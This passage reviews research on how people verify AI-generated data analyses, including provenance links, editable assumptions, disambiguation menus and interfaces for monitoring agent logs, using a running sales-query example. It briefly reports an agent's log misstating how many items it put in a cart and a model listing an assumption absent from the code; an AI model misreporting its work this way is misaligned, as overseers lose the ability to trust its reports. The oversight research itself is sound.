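People judged claims roughly twice as fast with charts as with tables. Charts helped most with claims about patterns, such as whether two quantities rise together, where accuracy was 88% with charts and 68% with tables. For claims about outliers, people were less accurate with charts (60% compared with 72.5%) but more confident. The difference in accuracy was five judgments out of 40, which could easily be chance, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an outlier.

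In the interviews, all 20 participants said they hadn't scrutinized the individual data points in the displays, but 15 said a summary figure without those points would have made them less confident. Some used the points for a rough check, such as whether an average fell in the middle. That can catch a gross error but not a missing order or a refund, and the points would look just as reassuring if the system had fetched the wrong rows.

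People paid more attention to the filters. Nineteen of the 20 participants said the filters made them more confident that the system had found the right data, and several compared the filters with the wording of the claim. This comparison is more useful than glancing at the points, because a filter such as "Month = Jan" next to a claim about the first quarter shows the error directly. One participant paid less attention to the filters after coming to trust the system, so the benefit may fade with use.

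#### Lower trust, same behavior

In the PaperTrail study, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links from sentences to passages in the papers, like those in commercial chatbots, for the other. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked them to spend about 20 minutes on each draft.

People trusted the language model significantly less with PaperTrail (p = 0.015), but they didn't edit the draft more. The final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, where 1 means an unchanged draft, and this difference could easily be chance. People's confidence in their own work didn't change significantly either.

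With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also left more of its text unchanged (r = 0.57). With PaperTrail, that relationship disappeared (r = 0.06). Under time pressure, a researcher could doubt the draft and still submit it. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said the time limit led to more dependence on the AI and less checking.

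The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, because someone who checks every claim and finds the draft correct will leave it alone, just like someone who checks nothing. The study didn't assess whether the final texts were accurate, so we can't tell whether the drop in trust was justified. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and ratings of trust and usability were closely related in both conditions. Some of the lost trust may have been irritation with the interface, even though the trust questions were only about the language model.

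*MATSA* (Mathur, Siu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its links from answers to table rows and columns increased users' trust and saved time.

### How reliably can software find the right cells?

A database can record which rows a query used, and Deutch and colleagues use a database engine that does this. Links based on this record correctly show those rows, even when the query is wrong. No such record exists when a language model reads a table and writes an answer, so software has to create the links another way.

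Three SymGen researchers checked the placeholder references in 20 basketball summaries for each of two models and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. A simpler method, which searches the table for a number that matches the text, was right only 35 to 46% of the time. The tables had more than 600 fields on average, so a number such as 30 could appear in many places.

Adding links to an answer that already exists is harder. *TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with GPT-4o. It picks out the relevant columns and rows, breaks the question into smaller ones, finds the cells that answer each of them and connects those cells to phrases in the answer. The smaller questions help when the necessary cells don't contain the answer itself. For example, the answer that an event lasted 50 seconds depends on two cells, a start time of 19:00:00 and an end time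 of 19:00:50.

They tested TraceBack on about 1,500 examples that people had labeled by hand. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that belong, and recall is the share of necessary cells that the system highlights:

| Tables | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, with short descriptions (ToTTo) | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| Wikipedia, with longer answers (FetaQA) | 89.8% | 78.8% |
| Airlines' annual reports (AITQA) | 52.4% | 95.2% |

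These results are generally much better than those of earlier methods, but not good enough for someone to accept the links without question. TraceBack missed about a third of the necessary cells on the ToTTo tables, and nearly half of the cells it highlighted on the airline tables were irrelevant. The system's design seems partly responsible for the irrelevant cells, because precision rose to 86.3% when Anvekar and colleagues removed the step that narrows the table. Newer models would probably also do better.

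Human labelers didn't fully agree on the right cells either, though their agreement was substantial (0.72 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). The researchers also inspected 500 examples from each of two older datasets and found labeling errors in 21.7% of the ToTTo examples and 55.3% of the FetaQA examples. The system handles only one table at a time, so it couldn't trace the sales query through its join.

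Even perfect scores on this test wouldn't make such links a good check on a query. TraceBack receives a question and an answer and looks for cells that support the answer, which may not be the cells the original calculation used. Like a paraphrase written from the user's question, the links could give a sensible justification for an answer that was produced another way.

### Correct links to a wrong calculation

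Links to table cells show which inputs a calculation used, but the calculation can still be wrong. An example in the MATSA paper shows this, apparently by accident. An AI-written answer gives a company's revenue as 201,351 million in 2017 and 199,014 million in 2016, and the system links both figures to the right row and columns. The answer then gives the total as 409,365 million, but the correct sum is 400,365 million.

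The same answer reports revenue of 11.99 and 11.55 cents per mile for the two years, again with correct links, and adds them to get 23.54 cents for the whole period. The addition is right this time, but the total makes no sense, because revenue per mile over two years must lie between the two annual values. A reader who clicked every link in the answer would find the right number each time but could still miss both mistakes.

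Links are especially weak when two reasonable calculations use the same cells. In the film rental example from Xu and colleagues, both versions of the average price per day depend on the same two prices and two rental periods, so their links would be identical. The label that Berant and colleagues put on the column heading helps readers distinguish a sum from an average, but readers need a formula or a description to see whether the division came before or after the averaging.

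### The order that no link can reach

Suppose the manager has corrected the month in the sales query but not the other two errors. The result is now 700 for North and 300 for South, with these links:

| Total | Linked orders |
|---|---|
| North 700 | Order 1 (100), order 2 (200), order 4 (400, refunded) |
| South 300 | Order 3 (300) |

The link from 700 is useful. If the screen shows whole rows, the link takes the manager to the "yes" in order 4's refund column, and they may realize that the total includes refunded money.

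Neither total links to order 5, worth 500, because the inner join dropped it and lineage includes only rows that contributed to a result. More accurate links wouldn't reveal the omission. The manager could click on both totals, confirm that every linked order belongs there and add up the amounts correctly, and still not notice that a third of the quarter's recorded orders by value is missing.

To find order 5, the manager has to start from the orders table and look for rows without a link. The outermost set in Berant and colleagues' scheme would partly help, because it lights every cell in a column the query uses. If the scheme were extended to joins, order 5's amount of 500 would be lit but not colored, while the other four amounts would be colored. But this difference would be hard to spot in a long table, and a three-row sample would include order 5 only by chance.

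PaperTrail works from the sources toward the answer, so it can list relevant claims that the answer leaves out. A sales assistant could similarly list the orders that didn't contribute to any total. In a large database, the query would be right to exclude most of those orders, so the list would need to group them by the operation that removed them. For the original query, the list would have two entries: one order worth 500 with no matching customer, and two orders worth 600 from outside January.

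## Does exposing editable assumptions catch misunderstandings?

Suppose the manager has corrected the month and the join in the sales query, leaving only the refund error. The result is now 700 for North, 300 for South and 500 with no region. An accurate description of the query would be "Add up the orders from January to March by region, including orders whose customer has no region on file". The manager could compare this word by word with "total sales by region in the first quarter" and find no conflict. But North is still 400 too high, because the query counts refunded orders as sales.

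An editable assumption would show that reading on the screen as "Refunded orders count as sales" and let the manager change it. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives a definition that helps decide what else to list. A choice is an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change the output for at least one possible input. Counting refunds fits this definition, and so does leaving out orders with no region, because the manager never said what to do with them. The January filter doesn't fit, because the manager asked for a quarter, which left no choice about including the other two months.

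Changing an assumption may not affect the output for the current data, even if it would for other data. For example, changing how refunds are handled has no effect while the January filter is in place. If the manager tried that edit first, a note such as "no refunded orders among the selected rows" would explain why the totals hadn't changed.

People often leave gaps in their requests, even when they are asking another person. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for basic queries. About 32% of the conversations included a request that needed clarifying. An expert can ask what the person meant, whereas a text-to-SQL system typically picks the most likely interpretation and runs the resulting query.

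### Menus for ambiguous words

Designers put such choices on screen before large language models existed. *DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) presented a system that draws charts from typed questions and adds a menu for each ambiguity it finds. For "show me medals for hockey and skating by country", one menu lets the user choose whether "medals" means the total or a breakdown into gold, silver and bronze. Another offers ice hockey and field hockey, and a third offers three kinds of skating. The system draws its best guess immediately, so the user can ignore the menus if the chart looks right.

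*Eviza* (2016) applied a similar idea to vague words. When a user asks for "large earthquakes near California", the system takes "large" to mean magnitude 5 or above and "near" to mean within 100 miles of the state's border, and shows both values as controls the user can adjust.

DataTone also saves corrections, so someone who chooses ice hockey once doesn't have to choose it again. Recent choices count for more than old ones. But the system also treats an unchanged menu as weak evidence that the user agrees with the default, so a manager who never noticed the menu would make that default slightly more likely next time.

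In one study, 16 people made an average of 5.4 correct charts in ten minutes with DataTone and 2.0 with IBM's Watson Analytics, a commercial product that answered questions by suggesting ones it could handle. Fourteen of them preferred DataTone. However, the two products differed in many ways besides the menus. The researchers also gave participants a fact and asked for a chart that demonstrated it, so participants knew roughly what a correct chart would show, whereas a manager asking for an unknown total wouldn't.

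DataTone would probably not help with refunds. It finds ambiguities in the data by matching words in the question with column names, cell values and a list of common terms. "Sales" might match several columns of amounts, but nothing in the question resembles a column called "Refunded".

### Asking a model to list its assumptions

A language model can list assumptions that don't correspond to any word in the question. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. Participants often had to work out the assumption from the code first, and some lost track of earlier assumptions in a long conversation.

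The researchers then built two systems on GPT-4 Turbo. Each gives the model the user's request and a summary of the data, with sample values from every column. The model must return its assumptions in a fixed format that pairs each one with an action. For the sales data, it might pair the assumption "Refunded orders are still sales" with the action "include them in the total". The interface turns each pair into text that the user can edit or delete, and the user can also add pairs.

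The systems differ in when they show the assumptions:

- Stepwise divides the analysis into small goals. It shows the assumptions and actions for one goal, writes and runs the code for that goal, and then moves on to the next.
- Phasewise shows the assumptions for the whole analysis first, grouped by column, with summary statistics for each column. It then shows a plan, and finally the code. The user can edit all three and can add a column that the model left out.

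In both systems the assumptions come first and the model writes code to match them. This makes the assumptions simple to edit, but the code may still not match them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that an edit sometimes appeared to have no effect on the model's output. If that happened with refunds, the screen would show "Exclude refunded orders" above a total that included them, and the manager would have more reason than before to trust the wrong number.

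Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, works from the code instead. It gives a model the request and the finished program, and asks it to list every decision the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. It links each assumption to specific lines of code by matching words and analyzing the program's structure. Assumptions taken from the code should be closer to what the program does, but the model can still invent one. In one of Wu's examples, the model reported that login tokens expire after an hour, although the code had no expiry rule.

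### What happens to earlier work after an edit

Changing an assumption means rewriting some of the analysis, which can undo corrections the user has already made. In Stepwise and Phasewise, an edit regenerates everything after it. Suppose the manager, or a colleague who knows Python, fixes the join in the code and then changes the refund assumption. The system writes new code from the revised assumptions, and the corrected join is lost unless the model happens to generate the same join. The old version remains in a separate tab, but the system doesn't merge the two versions.

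Editing the code by hand also doesn't update the assumptions above it, so the list can become wrong. One participant who lost a correction said the system "forgot about" it when regenerating. Several others learned to avoid editing early assumptions. Another participant wanted the system to highlight the parts that an edit had made invalid instead of rewriting them, which would at least show people what to recheck.

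AssumptionMiner tries to limit the damage by rewriting only the lines linked to the changed assumption. Wu tested this on 180 short programming tasks using GPT-4o:

| How the system applies a changed assumption | Share of the code that differs afterward | Programs that still compile |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole function | 55% | 100% |
| Ask the model to edit the code in place | 31% | 100% |
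| Rewrite only the linked lines | 24% | 83% |

The targeted method changes the least code but breaks one program in six. Most of the failures occurred because other code in the program depended on the old version of the changed lines. The sales query has similar dependencies. Switching to a left join keeps order 5, but the query then needs a way to label sales with no region.

Wu didn't test whether the programs that compiled made the requested change, so some may contain errors that, unlike compilation failures, produce no error message. The tasks were general programming exercises, not database queries, and the study had no users.

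### More control, but no clear gain in detection

Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested their two systems with 18 people who were proficient in Python and regularly analyzed data. Each person did two tasks with Stepwise, two with Phasewise and two with a chat baseline similar to ChatGPT's data analysis tool. Each task had a 15-minute limit and contained two problems that the AI would run into without help. The researchers ran every task ten times on each system beforehand to confirm that the AI always failed.

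One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products. The AI missed the company's sub-brands and mishandled a ratings column that needed cleaning. Another was to find popular dramas with only one genre. The AI counted "Unknown" as a genre and didn't remove some extreme vote counts.

Participants knew that finding and correcting the AI's mistakes was their job. When they believed the answer was right, they told the experimenter, who checked it and gave a hint if a problem remained. The number of hints is therefore a direct count of errors that people had failed to catch:

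| | Chat baseline | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time on completed tasks | about 9 minutes | about 10 minutes | about 11 minutes |

In 31 of the 108 attempts, experienced analysts declared success while a problem remained, even though they could read the code and knew that the AI made mistakes. The hint counts favor the new designs, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606), and so could the differences in time.

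The ratings were much more favorable. People felt significantly more in control with both new designs and found it easier to intervene when the AI went wrong. They also rated verification as significantly easier, but both p-values were 0.016, right at the threshold the researchers had set. People didn't report feeling more successful with the new designs.

Editable assumptions may help people catch problems as well as make them feel better. If each hint came from a separate attempt, people missed a problem in 36% of attempts with the baseline and 22% with Stepwise. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 7 points in the baseline's favor to 35 points in Stepwise's favor. A real improvement of 14 points would be valuable, but detecting it reliably would take about 170 attempts with each design, and the study had only 36. Some of Stepwise's advantage may also come from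 its unfinished tasks, because people who ran out of time could not declare a wrong answer correct.

#### A baseline with assumptions of its own

The baseline was also stronger than an ordinary chat window that gives only an answer. It listed the AI's assumptions and actions before the code, and people could inspect the intermediate variables, as in the new designs. The experiment therefore compared editable assumptions with read-only ones, so it can't show whether listing assumptions is better than hiding them.

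Being able to edit assumptions may make people read them more critically, but the evidence for this is one participant's impression. This person said that editable assumptions invited criticism, whereas with the baseline's fixed list they would "just go with it".

The new designs had other advantages too, since only they let people edit the code or ask questions about the data in a side panel. Participants used the panel's data queries 82 times, mostly to understand the data. One participant working with Phasewise noticed the problem of an "Unknown" genre in the column statistics, then fixed it by editing the assumption.

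Many of the planted problems were mistakes whatever the person meant, such as averaging badly converted ratings, rather than misunderstandings, such as whether "Nivea" should include its sub-brands. The study didn't report which kind people missed more often. Because every task contained errors, it also couldn't measure false alarms, though a list of assumptions might well lead people to "correct" choices that were already right.

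### Choosing a reading from a menu or in conversation

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, studied errors of interpretation more directly. In their main example, which closely matches the refund problem, "What was the total sales revenue?" has several answers, depending on how the company treats refunded, canceled and partly returned orders. They compared two ways of resolving such ambiguities. In conversational disambiguation, the system asks about one ambiguity at a time and the user replies in words. In structured disambiguation, the system lists all the ambiguities it has found, with a set of options for each.

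One question in their retail data asks for "the total revenue for each nation in 1995". The user has to decide whether revenue is before or after discounts, whether it includes returned items, whether the nation is the customer's or the supplier's, and which of four dates must fall in 1995. These choices combine into 32 possible queries. A single menu of complete sentences would need 32 entries, while four separate menus need ten options in total. For vague phrases such as "high transaction amount", the user sets a number with a slider.

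After each selection, the system writes the query and shows the result, so the user can switch between interpretations and compare the numbers. If the manager switched one option, the figure for North would drop from 700 to 300, which shows that refunds matter more clearly than any description could. Users can also dismiss an ambiguity they think the system flagged by mistake.

Hu and colleagues first tested the methods with a simulated user, a language model that knew the intended reading. They estimated effort from the amount of text the user had to read and write:

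| Method, using OpenAI's o4-mini | Correct final queries | Estimated user effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, one question allowed | 31.5% | 20 |
| Conversation, no limit on questions | 43.7% | 34 |
| List of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Separate menus (structured) | 42.4% | 18 |

Separate menus were about as accurate as an unlimited conversation and took roughly half the effort. However, the measure of effort favors menus, because choosing an option takes less text than writing a reply. The simulated user also knew every intended reading, so it couldn't overlook a menu or choose the wrong option. The test therefore measures how well each method conveys an answer the user already has.

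Eight people who regularly analyze data then used both methods, asking three questions with each, two from the benchmark and one of their own. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their effort at an average of 3.50 with conversation and 2.63 with menus, and their frustration at 2.88 and 2.00. They also found it clearer with menus how the system had interpreted their question (5.75 compared with 5.13). Their confidence in the result was nearly the same (5.38 and 5.25), a difference equal to one participant giving a rating one point higher.

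Hu and colleagues report only ratings from this study, not whether people ended up with the right query. Both systems asked about ambiguities, so the study doesn't show whether asking is better than silently choosing an interpretation. The ratings do suggest that menus are the more comfortable way to ask. It's also mildly reassuring that people found the system clearer without becoming much surer of its answers, though eight people are too few to be confident of this.

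To deal with the number of choices, Chan and colleagues' system, PleaSQLarify, asks first about the choice that would narrow down the possible queries most. It has a model write many candidate queries, groups those that do similar things, and picks a new question after each answer. In a study with 12 people, participants discovered readings of their questions that they hadn't anticipated. This could help a manager who has never thought about refunds, but the system can only ask about differences among the candidates. If the model includes refunds in every query, the system won't ask about them. This could happen often, since all four models that Xu and colleagues tested on film rentals chose the same average.

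### Long lists with gaps

A list of assumptions should be complete but short enough to read. Phasewise showed the most at once, and people found it significantly more overwhelming than the baseline (p = 0.008). One participant complained that some of the assumptions about columns were irrelevant to the task. Others wanted to see a result before reading any assumptions, which seems reasonable, because it's hard to judge whether a choice matters without knowing how it affects the answer.

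People may also skip the assumptions that most need their judgment. *MUSE* (2026) tests a tool for monitoring data-analysis agents. It reports that the agents' most frequent mistake was making unverified assumptions about the data's structure, yet participants seldom acted on warnings about interpretation.

Long lists would be easier to defend if they were complete, but current models leave things out as well. Hu and colleagues had models list every ambiguity and every reasonable reading for 311 tasks:

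| Model | Found everything | Found everything and added nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 9% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 59% | 0% |

GPT-5 found the most, but every list it produced included something extra. Some of the models' additions were false ambiguities, and others repeated a reading in different words, such as "Q4 of 1996 and full year 1997" alongside the equivalent range of dates. The test is strict because one missing option counts as a failure, and GPT-6 Sol left out at least one on 59% of tasks. It wrote a correct query 75% of the time when given the right interpretation and 52% when it had to find the ambiguities itself.

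Hu and colleagues classify the choice behind the refund error, whether to include or exclude returned items, as an ambiguity about the calculation. All three models they examined in detail were especially poor at detecting this type. People also struggle to list every ambiguity and its possible readings. After the researchers' own first round of labeling, more than 60% of the questions still had errors, such as missing ambiguities or readings.

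Wu's results for programming are similar. The best combination of open models listed about as many assumptions as the reference list, but it missed roughly a third of the reference assumptions, and roughly a third of those it listed didn't match any in the reference. These were older models, and newer ones would probably do better. The test could still undercount omissions, because GPT-4o wrote the reference list and any assumption GPT-4o overlooked doesn't count as missing.

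An incomplete list of assumptions could be worse than none if people treat it as complete. If the assistant shows the manager four assumptions, about the dates, the region, the currency and the missing customer, and all four are right, the manager may see even less reason to ask about refunds. Stepwise and Phasewise both let people add their own assumptions, but only someone who has already thought of refunds would add one about them. Listing alternatives beside each step isn't a dependable substitute, since Virk and Liu found that people often missed a flaw even when the alternatives pointed directly to it.

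A company can shorten the list by settling recurring choices in advance. Hu and colleagues did this for conventions such as whether to round numbers or return ties, which would otherwise have made almost every question ambiguous. If the company wrote down that sales exclude refunds, the assistant could show the manager that rule as a fixed setting instead of asking each time.

To find choices that nobody has written down, a system could look for assumptions in the data as well as in the question. For each yes-or-no column that the query ignores, it could rerun the query without the "yes" rows and list the column only if a total changes. This check would list refunds after the month and join were corrected, but it would find nothing on the original query, so the system would have to repeat it after every correction.

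## How can people check long analyses and spreadsheets built by AI agents?

A few lines can describe the sales query because it has one join, one filter and one sum. An AI agent, a system that plans a task and carries out many steps without asking a person to approve each one, can turn the same request into a much longer analysis. To write a first-quarter sales report, it might inspect the files, clean the customer list, run a dozen scripts, retry the ones that fail and draw several charts. An inner join can still drop order 5, but the join is now one line in one of those scripts, and every later step builds on its output.

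An AI agent's full log contains the evidence needed to check its analysis, but few people will find it there. *MUSE* observed seven data scientists working with AI agents and coding assistants. Three of them relied on the tool unless a result looked wrong, an approach that almost always misses errors in results that look right.

Popular assistants mostly either show users the log of an analysis or hide it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *AdaLens* that ChatGPT and the data assistant Julius AI can run long analyses but present them mainly as a sequence of text and code. For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people about analyzing data with such tools. ChatGPT collapsed its code by default at the time. Seven of the eight hardly opened the code while it was being written, though six inspected it afterward, especially when the findings mattered. ChatGPT may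 have changed since then, and neither paper measured how well its users catch errors.

An interface for long analyses has to leave out most of the agent's log. Designers have tried expandable summaries, graphs of the analysis, extra spreadsheet columns that hold each intermediate result, and warnings beside suspicious steps. All of these can omit the one detail that matters, and the log itself can also be wrong about what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. In one session, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a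 wrong answer.

### Helper columns and summary rows

Spreadsheet users often split a complicated formula into helper columns, each holding one part of the calculation. *ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) automates this for AI-generated code. The Excel add-in describes a generated column in English and lets the user expand it into helper columns, which show the formula's intermediate results as intermediate tables do for a query.

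In one example, a user asks for a column of people's initials. The first few rows look right, but the results are blank for two people further down who have no middle name. Expanding the column once gives a helper column with the first two initials and another with the last. Expanding it again separates the first initial from the middle one and shows that the missing middle name made the whole result blank.

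ColDeco also helps people find the rows worth looking at. It labels each value by simple properties, such as whether it is missing, positive or one of a few categories, and groups rows with matching labels. It then shows one "summary row" from each group, with the group's size. The initials form one group of nine rows and another of two, so the blank results appear near the top however long the table is.

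Unlike an ordinary sample, the summary rows include rare cases. If a spreadsheet looked up the region for each order, the same method would put order 5 in its own group because its region is blank. The method would be less useful for refunds because ColDeco shows only the columns the calculation uses.

#### Most people missed the bugs

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 people, most of whom had a lot of experience with spreadsheets. Each person judged four AI-generated columns, two with helper columns available and two without. They had the English descriptions and summary rows throughout, and up to seven minutes per task. Two of the four outputs were correct and two had bugs that affected a few rows:

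| Output | Judged correctly | Misjudged or out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (48 attempts) | 43 | 5 |
| Wrong (48 attempts) | 20 | 28 |

Ferdowsi and colleagues tentatively conclude that people can diagnose generated code with the tool when they have enough time. Time was part of the problem, since 16 of the 28 failures on wrong outputs were timeouts. But even when people reached a verdict on a wrong output, they were mistaken 12 times out of 32. The two wrong outputs also came from the two harder tasks, so the study can't show whether people struggled because the outputs were wrong or because the tasks were complicated.

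Helper columns didn't improve the results. In a task about popular TV shows, two of 12 people found the bug with helper columns, compared with seven of 12 without them. That difference could be chance (p is about 0.09 if timeouts count as failures), but it gives no reason to expect a benefit. The bug was in the last branch of a chain of conditions, and people had to expand the column four times to reach it. They were also significantly less confident in their answers on this task with helper columns, so the feature didn't give them false confidence.

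People rated the usefulness of the values in helper columns at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the summary rows at 4.6. Despite the high rating, they tended to rank summary rows below the other features, and several didn't understand them. One said, "I still don't know what it means." Another suggested that the tool should explain how the groups differ. For order 5, a label such as "no region on file" would do that.

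The experiment had no group without ColDeco because the researchers thought its features would "trivially" be better than no tool. The results for helper columns show why that assumption needs testing.

### Drawing the analysis as a graph

Xie and colleagues built WaitGPT, which draws an analysis as a graph while the agent is still writing the code. Ordinary software parses the code and turns each table, operation and result into a box. For example, a join appears as a box marked "merge" with the names of the two tables, the type of join and the matching column. Small pictures of tables move along the lines between boxes, and each picture's height changes with the number of rows. People can open the data at any point, edit an operation's settings or ask the model about a single box.

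In the paper's example, an imaginary lecturer notices that a table of students has become shorter after a merge, so she corrects the matching column and runs the analysis again. The manager could find the lost order the same way in a small table. In a large one, the picture would hardly change, and a participant in the user study asked for the table's dimensions as numbers.

The study had 12 postgraduate students and ten tasks. Each person used WaitGPT for half of the tasks and a version without the graph for the other half. Both versions gave people the code with a comment explaining each line. The AI's output was wrong in six tasks and right in four, so unlike most experiments on long analyses, this one measured both missed errors and false alarms. Adding up the results for individual tasks gives:

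| | With the graph | Code and comments only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs detected | 24 of 36 (67%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

People did slightly better on both measures with the graph, but the differences could easily be due to chance. All three extra detections came from one task, in which the AI had sorted values stored as text. Five of six people noticed this problem with the graph and two of six without it. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to how easily people could open the data table.

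In four of the other tasks, the AI had left something out, such as a filter or a step to remove duplicates. One of these tasks asked for the ten employees who currently had the highest salaries, and the AI failed to exclude people on leave, much as the sales query fails to exclude refunds. People detected 14 of 24 of these errors with the graph and 14 of 24 without it. The graph shows only the steps the agent took, so a missing step does not appear in it.

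The graph had a much larger effect on people's impressions. Ten of the 12 reported more confidence in the correctness of the results with the graph, and they found the work significantly less demanding. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement in detection, but it provides much stronger evidence that the graph makes checking feel easier.

#### Analyses that branch

Some agents pursue several lines of analysis at once. Liu and colleagues' AdaLens draws such an analysis as a storyline, in which each data column is a thread running through the steps that used it. A side panel summarizes which columns the analysis has covered. This might help people notice omissions, such as a sales analysis that never used the refunds column.

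Twelve students gave AdaLens an average usability score of 87 out of 100, and several said that seeing the process increased their trust or confidence. But the study had no comparison system and didn't measure whether anyone found an error. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared a new interface for reading agents' logs with an existing dashboard. Eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a log with the new interface and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They were looking up what an agent had done, which is easier than judging whether it should have done it. In BobFlow, a system by Bai, Huang and Li, the graph is also the workspace, and the analyst and the agent build it together.

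A clear picture of the process can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the process, a summary built around citations, and one built around a specification of the task. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The tasks were web searches, but a sales analysis that cleans, joins, filters and sums the data would also look reasonable as a flowchart.

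### Expandable summaries and warnings

MUSE is a second AI system that reads an agent's log as the agent works. It divides the log into stages, such as data cleaning or modeling, and has a language model describe each stage at five levels of detail. The user moves between levels with a slider. For the sales report, one stage might look like this:

| Level | What it contains | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
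| 1 | Title of the stage | "Data preparation" |
| 2 | Short summary | "Combined orders with customer regions" |
| 3 | Ordered list of steps | "Load both tables, match customers, save the result" |
| 4 | Files, commands and settings | "Inner join on customer, saved as a new file" |
| 5 | Raw code and output | The script and everything it printed |

The inner join doesn't appear until level 4, so someone who stays at level 2, like the imaginary sales manager in *MUSE*, would miss it unless something else prompted them to look further.

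Warnings are meant to provide that reason. After each stage, a model checks the script and log for 20 kinds of suspicious behavior. Thirteen concern the data, such as deleting too many rows or joining tables without checking for lost records, and seven concern the agent, such as stopping early or doing something different from what it said it would. If the model finds a problem, MUSE puts a badge on that stage.

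The rule about joins could catch the lost order, and a rule about departing from the request might catch the January filter. No rule covers refunds, because a general list of bad practices can't include what one company means by "sales".

Clicking on a warning opens an explanation with a link to the relevant file. The user can then choose from several suggested repairs, and MUSE passes the choice to the agent along with the context. The user can also select a result and ask for help verifying it. MUSE suggests a few checks and, if necessary, writes a separate script to run one.

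In the paper's example, this last feature checks only the arithmetic. The manager asks MUSE to verify an R² of 0.9296, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match actual sales. MUSE recalculates it and gets the same value, which reassures the manager. But if the test data had overlapped with the data used to build the model, the recalculation would probably have returned the same misleading figure.

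#### Three groups of five

The researchers compared three interfaces, with five people using each. One group saw the agent's raw log. Another saw layered summaries, modeled on an earlier system called DiLLS, with warnings from the same detector that MUSE uses. This group had to look up the context and make repairs themselves. The third group used MUSE.

Participants had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting delivery times or identifying customers likely to cancel a subscription. The agent ran on either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers counted a task as a success if they found no mistakes in how the finished analysis prepared the data or built and tested its model.

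| | Raw log | Layered summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Warnings shown to the group | None | 39 | 36 |
| Average number of warnings resolved | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

People did better with both kinds of summary than with the raw log, although with ten tasks per group, even the gap between 50% and 90% could be due to chance (p is about 0.14). They were significantly faster with MUSE than with the raw log, but not significantly faster than with the layered summaries. They also scrolled less with MUSE, 61 times per task compared with 147 for the raw log.

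Success in this study mostly reflects whether people finished in time. All seven failed tasks were recorded at the 30-minute limit. Nobody finished early with an analysis that the researchers then rejected, as would happen if someone missed a silent error. The results therefore suggest that summaries help people finish in time, but provide little evidence about whether they help people notice mistakes.

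#### Which warnings people acted on

MUSE and the layered summaries differed most clearly in how many warnings people resolved (p = 0.0118). Both groups had the same detector, so the most likely cause is that MUSE made repairs easier. Because the detector had already flagged these problems, the result doesn't show whether MUSE helps people find errors themselves.

*MUSE* also doesn't report how many warnings were correct, so it is unclear how many needed a fix, and the rate of false alarms could be high. If the averages are per person, the MUSE group resolved about 14 of its 36 warnings and the other group about four of its 39, yet the researchers passed nine of ten analyses in each group. Either many warnings were about things that didn't count as mistakes, or the grading was too lenient to catch the mistakes that remained.

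People most consistently acted on warnings about method. The main example is "single-split evaluation", where the agent tests a model on only one portion of the data instead of several. Warnings about method led to seven requests for revision. Warnings about the data's meaning or organization led to only two revisions and one question, although one kind, "unverified schema assumptions", made up 56% of all warnings.

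The researchers conclude that people respond to warnings that come with a ready fix and tend to leave unaddressed those that need knowledge of the subject. This is plausible, and discouraging for errors like the refunds, but two details of the study make the pattern less informative than it looks.

The researchers had instructed the agent to use a single split, so the warning that people acted on most flagged a problem built into the agent, and the fix was a standard one. Many of the ignored warnings may have been safe to ignore. An "unverified schema assumption", for example, means that a script used a column without first checking that it existed. Python normally stops with an error message if the column is missing, so this mistake seldom goes unnoticed. A better test would insert errors of meaning that change the result and offer equally convenient fixes for them.

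#### More trust with the same success

People who used MUSE found intermediate results much easier to verify than people who had layered summaries did, and they agreed much more strongly that the system helped them trust its outputs (p < 0.001 for both). The choice of interface accounted for 97% of the variation in the trust ratings. However, the two groups successfully completed the same number of tasks, and the MUSE group used the verification feature only five times in ten tasks.

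The extra trust might be partly justified, because resolving more warnings could have improved the analyses in ways a pass-or-fail grade doesn't capture. The study can't show whether it was, since it didn't measure whether people trusted good analyses more than bad ones.

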